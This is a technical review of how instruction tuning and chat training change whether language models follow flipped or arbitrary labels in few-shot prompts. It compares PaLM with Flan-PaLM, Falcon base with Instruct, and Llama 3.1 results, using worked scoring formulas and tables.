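# How instruction tuning and chat training affect whether language models follow flipped or arbitrary labels in a prompt

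## How flipped and arbitrary labels separate prior knowledge from examples

In-context learning means that a language model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, to sort film reviews by sentiment, a user can paste in a few reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. The model supplies the missing label by predicting how the text continues. Each labeled review is called a demonstration. The practice spread with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have disagreed since then about what models learn from the demonstrations.

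Most people now use models that have been further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and this training seems to change how a model uses demonstrations. When a prompt marks glowing reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", a tuned model tends to keep to the ordinary meaning of those words more than its untuned predecessor does. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found this for Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Several quite different causes could produce this behaviour, and telling them apart depends on what a given prompt can show.

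### One prompt, three sets of labels

| | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cast was superb." | positive | negative | foo |
| "I left after twenty minutes." | negative | positive | bar |
| "A warm, funny film." | ? | ? | ? |
| Answer from the meaning of the label words | positive | positive | none |
| Answer from the demonstrations | positive | negative | foo |

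When the labels are ordinary words, high accuracy doesn't show whether a model is relying on the demonstrations or on prior knowledge. It may answer "positive" because the demonstrations pair praise with that word, because it already tended to use the word that way (its semantic label prior), or through some combination of the two. Wei and Zhou (2023) start from this point in a blog post also titled *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The demonstrations may add very little. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, to classify sentences from film reviews. It scored 90.4% with no demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correct ones.

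Flipped labels put a model's prior knowledge in conflict with the examples in its prompt. The experimenter swaps the labels throughout, so the demonstrations consistently follow the reverse of the usual rule. A model that then calls a warm, funny film "negative" has taken the rule from the prompt. This is label-following, which means predicting by the mapping in the demonstrations even when it contradicts the labels' ordinary meaning. Researchers also routinely flip labels to check that a model uses its examples. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) found that models did worse with flipped examples than with no examples in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. This suggests that the models took something from the labels, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why wrong labels were worse than none.

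Arbitrary labels remove the label prior. The word "foo" has no ordinary connection with praise, so a model can beat chance only by using the pairings in the prompt. Labels that look neutral can still suggest a class. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that even "0" leans towards "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested both assignments of the labels A and B and found them about equally easy for models to learn, which is good evidence that the models had no prior preference for either assignment.

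A model given foo/bar labels can still use its knowledge of English to group favourable reviews together, but it has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which group. When Wei and colleagues also replaced the words of the inputs with other words at random, even the largest models they tested performed at about chance level on almost every dataset.

Flipped and arbitrary labels are most informative when used together. A model that fails on both may be unable to learn a mapping from examples. A model that follows arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but not flipped ones can evidently learn a mapping, and something about the familiar words interferes. Wei and colleagues measured a gap of 74 percentage points between the two tests on film reviews for text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model.

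Some evidence suggests that models use different internal components to follow demonstrations and to follow word meaning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models of three to four billion parameters handle prompts with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models rely on attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads write the class of each sentence into the position of the label that follows it. Heads in later layers then match the new sentence to those records and copy the corresponding label. When the labels were meaningful words, the same types of head produced the part of the answer that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows word meaning came from outside this circuit.

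### The random-label puzzle

Much of the interest in flipped labels comes from a surprising result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested six language models, each with two methods of reading off an answer, on 26 datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes did more harm. For example, with the more usual method of reading off answers, replacing the real label set with random English words lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. The models apparently needed to see the available labels and what the inputs looked like much more than they needed correct pairings.

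Pan and colleagues call this ability task recognition and give it a definition. If $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the example inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ their labels, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The left side of the equation conditions on the input-label pairs, while the right side conditions on the inputs and the labels separately, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would change nothing. The paper's other term, task learning, refers to cases where the pairing does matter.

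Random labels are a rather weak test of task learning, though. On a two-class task, about half of them are right by chance, and the demonstrations as a whole contain no rule, so even a model that can learn from the pairings might well fall back on its prior knowledge. Flipped labels provide a rule that competes with that knowledge. The 2022 data already showed a hint of this difference, with one model, GPT-J, losing nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was wrong.

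Averages also hid large effects on individual datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply, reported a difference of as much as 80 points between correct and entirely incorrect labels for GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues tested only one model above 20 billion parameters and used a fixed, fairly small number of demonstrations, whereas the harm from random labels grows with model size and the number of demonstrations. The original result is therefore probably best read as a finding about smallish models and short prompts. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced it within that range, but also found that when all the demonstrations carried the same label, accuracy on test items of the missing class fell to 12% or less in six models of up to eight billion parameters. A flipped-label prompt therefore has to contain both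 labels, because otherwise a model that is only copying the repeated label could appear to be following the flipped labels.

### Two ways to score the same answers

In some papers on flipped labels, low accuracy means that the model followed the flipped labels, and in others it means that the model didn't, because the papers use different answer keys. Under ordinary-label scoring, which Wei and colleagues use in their main experiments, the demonstrations have flipped labels but the test answers keep their usual ones, so accuracy below 50% on a two-class task shows label-following. Under flipped-label scoring, which Kossen and colleagues use, the experimenter also flips the test answers, so accuracy above 50% shows label-following.

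If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly with ordinary labels and then flips every answer, it scores 90% against the flipped labels and 10% against the ordinary ones. The ordinary-label score is 10% rather than 0% because flipping also turns the model's 10 errors into answers that match the ordinary labels.

| Response to flipped demonstrations | Ordinary-label scoring | Flipped-label scoring |
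|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the ordinary meaning throughout | 90% | 10% |
| Follows the demonstrations throughout | 10% | 90% |
| Follows them on half the reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Gives every review the same label (balanced test set) | 50% | 50% |

The bottom three rows are the awkward ones. Suppose a model judges sentiment with accuracy $a$ whichever rule it uses, and follows the demonstrations on a fraction $f$ of the reviews. Its score against the ordinary key is then

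$$s = (1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{a-s}{2a-1}.$$

At $f = 0.5$, the score is 50% for any value of $a$, so a perfectly competent model that is split evenly between two rules gets the same score as one that guesses.

Krishna Kumar reports a real case in which the Llama model that had scored 92.5% was given eight flipped demonstrations. It then matched the true labels 47.4% of the time and the flipped labels 52.6% of the time. On the mixture assumption, it followed the demonstrations on about 53% of the sentences. It might equally have become confused, which is closer to his own reading that small models cannot learn a reversed classifier from a few examples. He partly relies on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is not evidence, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. Better evidence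 would come from checking which individual answers changed, or from the same model's score on arbitrary labels.

The formula also shows why the 50% line is easy to over-read. A model that drops from 90% to 60% has not crossed it, yet on the same assumption the demonstrations decided more than a third of its answers. And small test sets blur the line itself. Wei and colleagues used 100 test items per dataset to save money, which gives a standard error of about 5 points near 50%, so a 45% on one dataset means little. Their clearest case is far outside that range. The average score of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. (That model belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, so instruction tuning does not rule out label-following altogether.)

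The two scores may not add up to 100%, because a model sometimes answers with a word that is neither label. Krishna Kumar's scores do add up to 100% because he discards such answers. With three or more classes, the chance level is not 50%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%, so Kossen and colleagues tracked the probabilities too. They found that large models could reach better-than-chance accuracy on flipped labels but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, even when the prompt held as many demonstrations as would fit.

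### What each stage of training rewards

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training rewards it for giving high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. When asked for the capital of France, such a model may continue with more questions about Germany and Italy, an example that Lambert (2025) uses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show how it differs from an assistant. Because a base model is trained to continue patterns in text, it can also continue a pattern of consistently swapped labels.

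Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but uses tasks phrased as instructions, each with a good answer, and normally trains the model only on the answer's tokens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version, which used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics.

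Post-training probably gives a model little reward for calling a good film "negative". Wei and colleagues point out that instruction tuning uses natural-language labels. Ouyang and colleagues included prompts with several worked examples, but their contractors wrote those examples to illustrate an instruction and presumably meant them to be correct.

Post-training also changes the format of the prompt. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that show whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant, whereas a base model receives plain text. Comparing a base model with its chat version can mix the effect of different weights with the effect of the template. When Liu gave instruction-tuned models plain-text prompts whose demonstrations all had the same label, accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. For one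 of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the chat template reduced the gap to 18 points. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, guard against this by testing each tuned model with a plain prompt and two chat-style ones, and reporting the best result.

### Three candidate explanations

Sorensen and colleagues separate two things that demonstrations can do. They can bring out a skill the model already has, or they can move it away from its prior expectations to a new pattern, an ability the paper calls in-context steerability. Flipped labels test steerability in a very bare form. If post-training reduces it, there are three main candidates for the reason, each of which has a counterpart in a Bayesian model of the choice between prior and evidence:

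- **Stronger semantic priors.** Post-training ties label words more tightly to their ordinary meanings, so the same demonstrations no longer outweigh them.
- **An expectation of benign prompts.** The model has learned to treat prompts as well-meant and correctly labelled, and so handles swapped labels as mistakes to read past.
- **Lost learning ability.** Post-training has damaged the capacity to pick up a new mapping from examples at all.

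These explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart using flipped labels alone, since under all of them the model answers "positive" to the warm, funny film. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" make it easier, because a damaged ability to learn from the examples should show up there too, while a stronger prior about the word "positive" would not apply.

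## PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the first paired comparison

Measuring how instruction tuning affects label-following requires two models that differ only in that tuning. Google had such pairs at three sizes. It trained PaLM, a base model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the same data and procedure each time. It then fine-tuned each of those models on tasks phrased as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. Wei and colleagues gave both versions the same prompts with flipped labels.

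*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that the instruction tuning covered about 1,800 tasks. The tuning ran for 40,000 steps on the two smaller models and 21,000 on the largest. It was supervised training on good answers, with no RLHF. Some of the training prompts contained worked examples, so Flan-PaLM had already been trained on the few-shot format. PaLM and Flan-PaLM received identical plain text, which avoids the chat-template problem that complicates comparisons with modern assistants.

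### How the experiment worked

Each prompt held 16 demonstrations per class, so 32 on a two-class task. Each demonstration had one line starting with "Input:" and another starting with "Output:". The prompts had no instructions explaining the task, but the labels conveyed much of it. For film reviews, they were "Positive Sentiment" and "Negative Sentiment".

The researchers then flipped a growing share of the demonstrations' labels, from none to all of them. Flipping 50% amounts to using random labels, and only at 100% do the demonstrations consistently show the reverse rule, so results at that end of the scale matter most here. Answers were scored against the ordinary labels, so accuracy below 50% indicates that a model is following the flipped ones. Each test item had its own selection of demonstrations, so one unusual selection could not decide the result.

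Even a fully flipped prompt isn't perfectly consistent, because the datasets contain some odd labels. In a sample prompt from Wei and colleagues, the review fragment "feel a nagging sense of deja vu" is labeled "Positive Sentiment". Flipping changes this to "Negative Sentiment", the label most readers would choose. A few such cases among 32 demonstrations probably do little harm, but they are one reason a model that follows the demonstrations may not score exactly zero.

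The team used seven datasets in the paper, and two of them did not suit this comparison.

| Dataset | What the model has to judge | In the PaLM flipped-label test? |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a piece of a film review is positive or negative | Yes |
| SUBJ | Whether a sentence is subjective or objective | Yes |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | Yes |
| FP | Whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative | Yes |
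| ETHOS | Whether a comment is hate speech | Yes |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer a question calls for | No, since six classes have no obvious reverse |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | No, since 32 demonstrations exceeded the models' maximum prompt length |

That leaves five datasets, although Wei and colleagues write six in the caption to their main figure for this comparison. Six would be right if only TREC were omitted, so they probably overlooked that RTE was omitted too. The discrepancy matters little because, with 100 test items per dataset, the standard error of an average near 50% is 2.2 percentage points for five datasets and 2.0 for six.

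### The result with every label flipped

PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31%. No Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%.

The mixture formula from the previous section converts these scores into rough rates of label-following. If the PaLM model that scored 31% could classify the test items with 80% to 100% accuracy, it followed the demonstrations on 82% to 69% of the test items. A Flan-PaLM model that stayed above 50% followed them on less than half. The two scores differ by at least 19 points, or about six standard errors, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the gap.

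Greater skill at the tasks doesn't explain Flan-PaLM's higher score either. When a model follows flipped demonstrations more than half the time, extra skill lowers its score, because the model more often gives the opposite of the correct answer. A model that follows them on 74% of items scores about 31% if its underlying accuracy is 90%, and 26% if its accuracy is perfect. Flan-PaLM scored above 50%, so it must have followed the demonstrations less often.

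Answers outside the label set make the estimated rates for PaLM less certain than the formula suggests. Wei and colleagues mention that models, especially small ones, occasionally give such answers, for example by trying to answer one of the QQP questions instead of judging whether the two are duplicates. The scoring counts these answers as errors, which makes them look like label-following. However, occasional answers of this kind could hardly produce a fall to 31%.

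Wei and colleagues write that the tuned Flan-PaLM models were unable to override their priors. That is correct by the 50% criterion, but a model that scores above 50% may still follow the flipped labels on many examples.

In the follow-up paper, Wei, Hou and colleagues tested the same Flan-PaLM models on six datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt, as a baseline for a new tuning method. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the flipped label, so here a high score shows label-following. The models scored 26.5% at 8 billion parameters, 23.8% at 62 billion and 20.7% at 540 billion. Compared with the models' accuracy on the same datasets with ordinary labels, these scores imply that the flipped demonstrations determined only about 5% to 8% of the answers. The largest model scored lower mostly because it was more accurate, so its score isn't evidence that label-following declines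 with size. With eight demonstrations, the models came close to ignoring the flipped labels altogether, though thirty-two would presumably have more influence.

### Differences between datasets

If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores on a single dataset has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so a small gap on one dataset is weak evidence. Consistency across datasets is much better evidence. With flipped labels, every Flan-PaLM model scored higher than the PaLM model of the same size on every dataset, in all 15 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since the same six models appear throughout, but noise alone would rarely produce such a uniform pattern. Some of the gaps at the smaller sizes may have come from greater skill, which raises the scores of models that mostly keep to the ordinary meaning of the labels.

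Flipping the labels on SUBJ lowered accuracy for every model Wei and colleagues tested, including the small ones whose accuracy hardly changed on other tasks. They write that the reason is unclear. One possibility is that the label words are a poor guide to this dataset. Judging by the sample prompt, the "subjective" sentences come from film reviews and the "objective" ones from plot summaries. One of the "objective" sentences reads "are they illusions, visions from the past, ghosts - or is it reality?" Few people would call that objective without seeing other examples. A model would then have only a weak prior to overcome, and the two kinds of text would still be easy to tell apart.

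Wei, Hou and colleagues list SUBJ among the datasets absent from Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning, yet the tuned models still followed its flipped labels less than PaLM did. At least some of Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels therefore extended beyond the datasets it had trained on with correct labels. If the resistance came only from memorizing those datasets, it would have little to do with instruction tuning in general.

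### Why size matters for the comparison

Across the model families in the paper, small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, while large models' accuracy fell well below 50%. Tuning can only remove label-following that a base model has, so the comparison can show the largest effect at the largest model size and a smaller one at 8 billion parameters.

If a model can't do a task, its accuracy can also stay flat as more labels are flipped. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, did no better than guessing on QQP and RTE even when all the labels were correct, so its failure to flip its answers on those tasks is not evidence of a strong prior.

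It may seem odd that larger models should follow flipped labels more readily, since they presumably also have firmer ideas about what "positive" means. Gao and Gao offer a good explanation, based on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran each prompt with ordinary labels and again with flipped ones. Each time they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

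$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P.$$

The demonstrations and the prior favor the same answer when the labels are ordinary and opposite answers when they are flipped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives $R$, the effect of the demonstrations, and half their difference gives $P$, the effect of the prior. In the base model with 0.6 billion parameters, $R$ was 1.07 and $P$ was 1.10, so they almost exactly cancelled on flipped prompts. At 8 billion parameters, $R$ was 3.90 and $P$ was 2.85. The prior had become much stronger, as expected, but the effect of the demonstrations had grown faster.

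A flipped-label score therefore depends on the balance between two quantities, and instruction tuning could change either or both. In Qwen3-4B, the only model Gao and Gao examined in a post-trained version, $R$ rose from 2.87 to 7.30 and $P$ from 2.52 to 6.75. Each became roughly two and a half times as large, so the ratio of $P$ to $R$ barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.92. In PaLM, by contrast, the balance clearly shifted towards word meaning. A result from one small model with 12 demonstrations per prompt can't overturn the PaLM finding, but it suggests that post-training doesn't always cause this shift.

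### More priors, or more weight on the same ones?

Wei and colleagues leave open whether the Flan-PaLM result occurs because instruction tuning makes a model rely more on the semantic priors it already has or because it gives the model more of them.

Suppose a base model with no demonstrations gives "Positive Sentiment" a probability of 80% for a warm review. On the "more priors" reading, tuning might raise that figure to 99%, because the model has now seen many correctly labeled reviews, and the same 32 flipped demonstrations would no longer be enough to outweigh it. On the other reading, the figure stays at 80%, but the demonstrations have less influence on the answer. The tuned model answers "Positive Sentiment" in both cases. Testing both versions without demonstrations would help, since only the first reading implies a large change there. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because instruction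 tuning also makes models better at answering without examples for more mundane reasons, such as knowing what form of answer to give.

In their blog post, Wei and Zhou dropped the alternative and wrote that tuning "must increase" the extent to which models rely on their priors. The flipped-label data don't justify "must". They show that the balance shifted from the prompt's labels toward the models' priors, but stronger priors would have caused the same shift even if models relied on them no more than before.

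Of the three explanations in the previous section, stronger semantic priors matches the "more priors" reading, and an expectation that prompts are correct fits the other reading. The worked examples in Flan-PaLM's training prompts presumably had correct labels, and a model that has seen only correct examples could learn to treat a label that looks wrong as a mistake. Wei and colleagues did not test for this. Lost learning ability looks like the weakest explanation for Flan-PaLM, because that model did better than PaLM on average when the labels were arbitrary.

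### The counterexample of text-davinci-002

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the mixture formula, this means the model followed the flipped demonstrations on about 84% of test items, at least as often as the best PaLM model did.

The sources disagree about which model fell from 90% to 22.5%. The paper attributes the drop to text-davinci-002, but Wei and Zhou attribute it to code-davinci-002, a Codex model that OpenAI trained on computer code as well as ordinary text. If they were right, the number would belong to a model without instruction tuning. The paper is probably more reliable, since it gives the more exact figure, and the counterexample does not depend on that number alone. Wei and colleagues also write in the paper that the sharp drop in large models is especially clear in the InstructGPT family, which includes text-davinci-002.

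The researchers did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 as they had compared Flan-PaLM with PaLM, because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two families, or even whether the base models were the same. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's documentation to work out which model each was built on. OpenAI had built text-davinci-001 on GPT-3's davinci, but text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002. With fully flipped labels, the GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance level. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 would therefore have suggested that instruction tuning makes models follow flipped labels, when much of the difference may have come from a better base model.

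The natural comparison for text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002. Wei and colleagues tested both models but did not analyse them as a pair. They remark that the sharp drop was less pronounced in the Codex family than in InstructGPT, which is the opposite of what one would expect if instruction tuning always suppressed label-following. However, this remark is about whole families and does not measure the difference between the two models.

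At least two explanations could reconcile the results for text-davinci-002 and Flan-PaLM. The base model of text-davinci-002 may have followed demonstrations so strongly that tuning could weaken this tendency and still leave the score far below 50%. The kind of tuning may also matter. Flan-PaLM was tuned on language-processing tasks with natural-language labels, which could tie label words closely to their usual meanings. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on the model's own answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The paper provides no evidence to distinguish between these two explanations.

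Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, so these results are not direct evidence about RLHF. OpenAI used it for the next model in the line, text-davinci-003, which Wei and colleagues did not test.

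## Later paired comparisons in open-weight models

Google kept PaLM's weights private, so other researchers could not repeat the Flan-PaLM comparison. Later comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, often in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Kossen and colleagues tested two such pairs, and Krishna Kumar tested one. In most of their results, the tuned model follows flipped labels less than its base model does, as with Flan-PaLM. However, one of the papers used prompts that leave the cause of the difference unclear.

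### Falcon and its Instruct versions

Kossen and colleagues tested the base and Instruct versions of the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models, at 7 and 40 billion parameters, on nine datasets. The prompts contained only examples and labels, with no instructions.

Most papers test a few fixed numbers of demonstrations, but this one traced a full learning curve for every model. A language model computes a probability for each token in a prompt from the tokens before it, so it predicts the first label with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on. The label probabilities from a single run therefore give the model's performance with any number of demonstrations. Falcon's limit of 2,048 tokens left room for 67 demonstrations on film reviews but only 15 on RTE, whose texts are longer.

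The table shows how much worse each model did with flipped labels than with ordinary ones when the prompt was full. When answers are scored against the flipped labels, a gap of zero would mean the model learned the reversed rule as well as the usual one.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Falcon-7B | 7B-Instruct | Falcon-40B | 40B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67 | 49 | 63 | 15 | 29 |
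| SUBJ (subjectivity) | 39 | 39 | 46 | 17 | 30 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 37 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 45 |
| Hate Speech | 28 | 20 | 42 | 20 | 53 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25 | 63 | 71 | 58 | 49 |
| MQP (medical questions) | 23 | 13 | −10 | 28 | 45 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 21 | 7 | −9 | 32 | 11 |
| RTE (entailment) | 15 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 48 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 30 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 22 |

*Gap in accuracy between ordinary and flipped labels, in percentage points.*

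The Instruct version has the larger gap in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The last four datasets deserve little weight, because many of the models barely beat chance on them even with correct labels. On the first five, the Instruct version has the larger gap in nine of the ten comparisons. The average gap over those five rises from 41 to 54 points at the smaller model size and from 29 to 41 at the larger.

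Individual entries are noisy, with standard errors of 4 to 9 points, because each condition had only 100 runs. The two increases in the averages are more reliable, since each is about three standard errors. Falcon-40B-Instruct learned reversed labels no better than the 7-billion-parameter base model by this measure.

The mixture formula from the first section turns these gaps into rates of label-following. On a two-class task, a model with accuracy $a$ that follows the demonstrations on a fraction $f$ of the items has a gap of

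$$\Delta = (1-f)(2a-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{2a-1}.$$

Assuming that all four models can classify film reviews with 90% accuracy, Falcon-7B followed the flipped labels on 39% of reviews and Falcon-7B-Instruct on 21%. Falcon-40B followed them on 81% and Falcon-40B-Instruct on 64%. Falcon-40B-Instruct therefore still followed the demonstrations on most reviews, though less often than its base model.

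The formula doesn't apply to Financial Phrasebank and AG News, which have three and four classes. Kossen and colleagues rotated the labels for these datasets, so that in AG News a sports story was labeled "business" and a business story was labeled "science and technology". A rotation is harder to learn than a swap, which may be why AG News has such large gaps for every model.

### Random labels as a check

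Instruction tuning could also widen the gap by making a model more accurate with ordinary labels, which would increase $2a-1$ even if $f$ stayed the same. This can't fully explain the larger gap for Falcon-40B on film reviews, because a rise in accuracy from 90% to 100% would only widen the gap from 15 points to 19. The explanation is more plausible at the smaller size.

Random labels lowered accuracy less in the Instruct versions than in the base models. On film reviews, they lowered the accuracy of Falcon-40B by 20.2 points and that of its Instruct version by 6.8. Over the first five datasets, the average loss fell from 13 points to 5 with tuning at 7 billion parameters, and from 22 to 16 at 40 billion. If tuning had only added skill, the Instruct versions should have lost more, because a more accurate model can lose more accuracy when the labels in its demonstrations are random. Tuning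 also made the models worse at learning flipped labels. Both results are what one would expect if the labels in the prompt had less influence on the tuned models' answers.

Demonstrations have less influence on the Instruct model than on the base model, which helps when the examples are carelessly labelled but hurts when an unusual labelling scheme is deliberate.

Hate speech stands out in both tests. For the larger pair, the loss from random labels dropped from 10.6 points to 0.8, while the gap on flipped labels rose from 20 to 53. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that assistant training data contains a lot of material about abusive language, which would make the model unusually likely to keep to these labels' usual meanings.

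### What the probabilities add

Besides accuracy, Kossen and colleagues report two measures based on the model's probabilities. Log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, and it falls when the model is wrong or unsure. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, regardless of which label is correct. In each pair of numbers below, the base model comes first and the Instruct version second.

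| Dataset | Loss of log likelihood, 7B | Loss of log likelihood, 40B | Rise in entropy, 7B | Rise in entropy, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.48 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| SUBJ | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.16 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.02 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
| Hate Speech | 0.19 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.31 |
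| AG News | 1.38 → 2.29 | 1.00 → 0.89 | 0.52 → 0.22 | 0.90 → 0.92 |

*Effect of flipping the labels, in nats.*

The log likelihoods agree with the accuracies, with the same single exception, and are far more precise. Their standard errors are at most 0.04, so nearly all of these differences between base and Instruct are much larger than noise alone would produce.

Entropy is harder to interpret when comparing a base model with its tuned version. It can stay low because the model has confidently learned the reversed rule or because it confidently keeps to the ordinary one. Falcon-7B-Instruct kept to the ordinary rule on AG News. Flipping the labels raised its entropy less than half as much as the base model's, but the typical probability it gave to the correct label fell by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of four for the base model.

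Entropy is more useful with random labels, which raised it on film reviews by 0.38 nats for Falcon-40B and 0.40 for the Instruct version. On AG News it rose by 0.92 for both. Random labels therefore affected the tuned model's confidence about as much as the base model's, even though they changed fewer of its answers. This is evidence against the tuned model simply ignoring labels, and is consistent with it having a stronger prior that takes more evidence to overturn. The 7-billion-parameter model may also have lost some ability in tuning, since Falcon-7B-Instruct was the only model in the study that failed to beat chance on an unfamiliar authorship task.

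Another experiment in the paper bears on whether models expect prompts to be correct. The researchers put the test item itself among ten demonstrations, with its flipped label, so that the model could look up the answer. Averaged over the models, one copy improved accuracy, and four copies made it perfect. Relying more on a repeated label is sensible if examples are sometimes mislabelled. Most of the models were base models, so some tolerance of wrong labels probably exists before any instruction tuning.

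When the rule changed from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through the prompt, or the other way round, models tended to follow the later rule, although they had seen equal numbers of demonstrations of each.

### The dispute over small models

Wei and colleagues wrote that small models do not change their predictions when the labels in a prompt are flipped, and that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues reject both claims in a later paper.

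The newer paper reports better results for small models following flipped labels than the earlier one did. LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from Meta, did as well with flipped labels as with ordinary ones on SUBJ, and Falcon-7B gave the flipped label on a sizable share of film reviews. The two papers tested different models, and the newer one also used longer prompts, with up to 140 demonstrations for LLaMA-2 compared with 32 in the earlier one. Either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

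The disagreement about large models is mostly over what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues require only that accuracy against the ordinary labels fall below 50%. Kossen and colleagues require a model to eventually predict flipped labels as accurately and confidently as ordinary ones. LLaMA-2-70B meets only the first criterion. With flipped labels, it came within 2 points of its ordinary accuracy on film reviews and matched it on hate speech, but its entropy stayed higher.

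The papers don't conflict on instruction tuning. The Falcon results extend the Flan-PaLM finding to another model family, though only for supervised tuning. Kossen and colleagues list the lack of RLHF-trained models as a limitation of their study.

### Llama 3.1 with eight demonstrations

Krishna Kumar tested eight open-weight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, including the base and Instruct versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The figures below are averages over five random selections of eight demonstrations. Answers are scored against the original, unflipped labels, so a lower score with flipped labels suggests that the model is following the prompt's labels more.

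| Dataset | Base, ordinary | Base, flipped | Base, drop | Instruct, ordinary | Instruct, flipped | Instruct, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 51.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 40.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 13.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 |
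| MRPC | 71.1 | 54.4 | 16.7 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 19.9 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 70.4 | 54.8 | 15.6 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 20.9 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 71.3 | 57.4 | 13.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 18.7 |
| AG News | 87.9 | 38.0 | 49.9 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 |

With flipped labels, the base model scores lower on six of the eight datasets. The drop in score from ordinary to flipped labels is a fairer measure because it accounts for the two models' difference in skill, and the base model's drop is larger on five of the eight. This result is weaker than the one from PaLM.

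On SNLI, MNLI and AG News, a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model followed the flipped labels, because these datasets have more than two classes and an answer can match neither the true label nor the flipped one. On AG News, 43.9% of the Instruct model's answers matched the true label, 20.8% matched the flipped one and 35% matched neither, so confusion accounted for much of the fall in accuracy.

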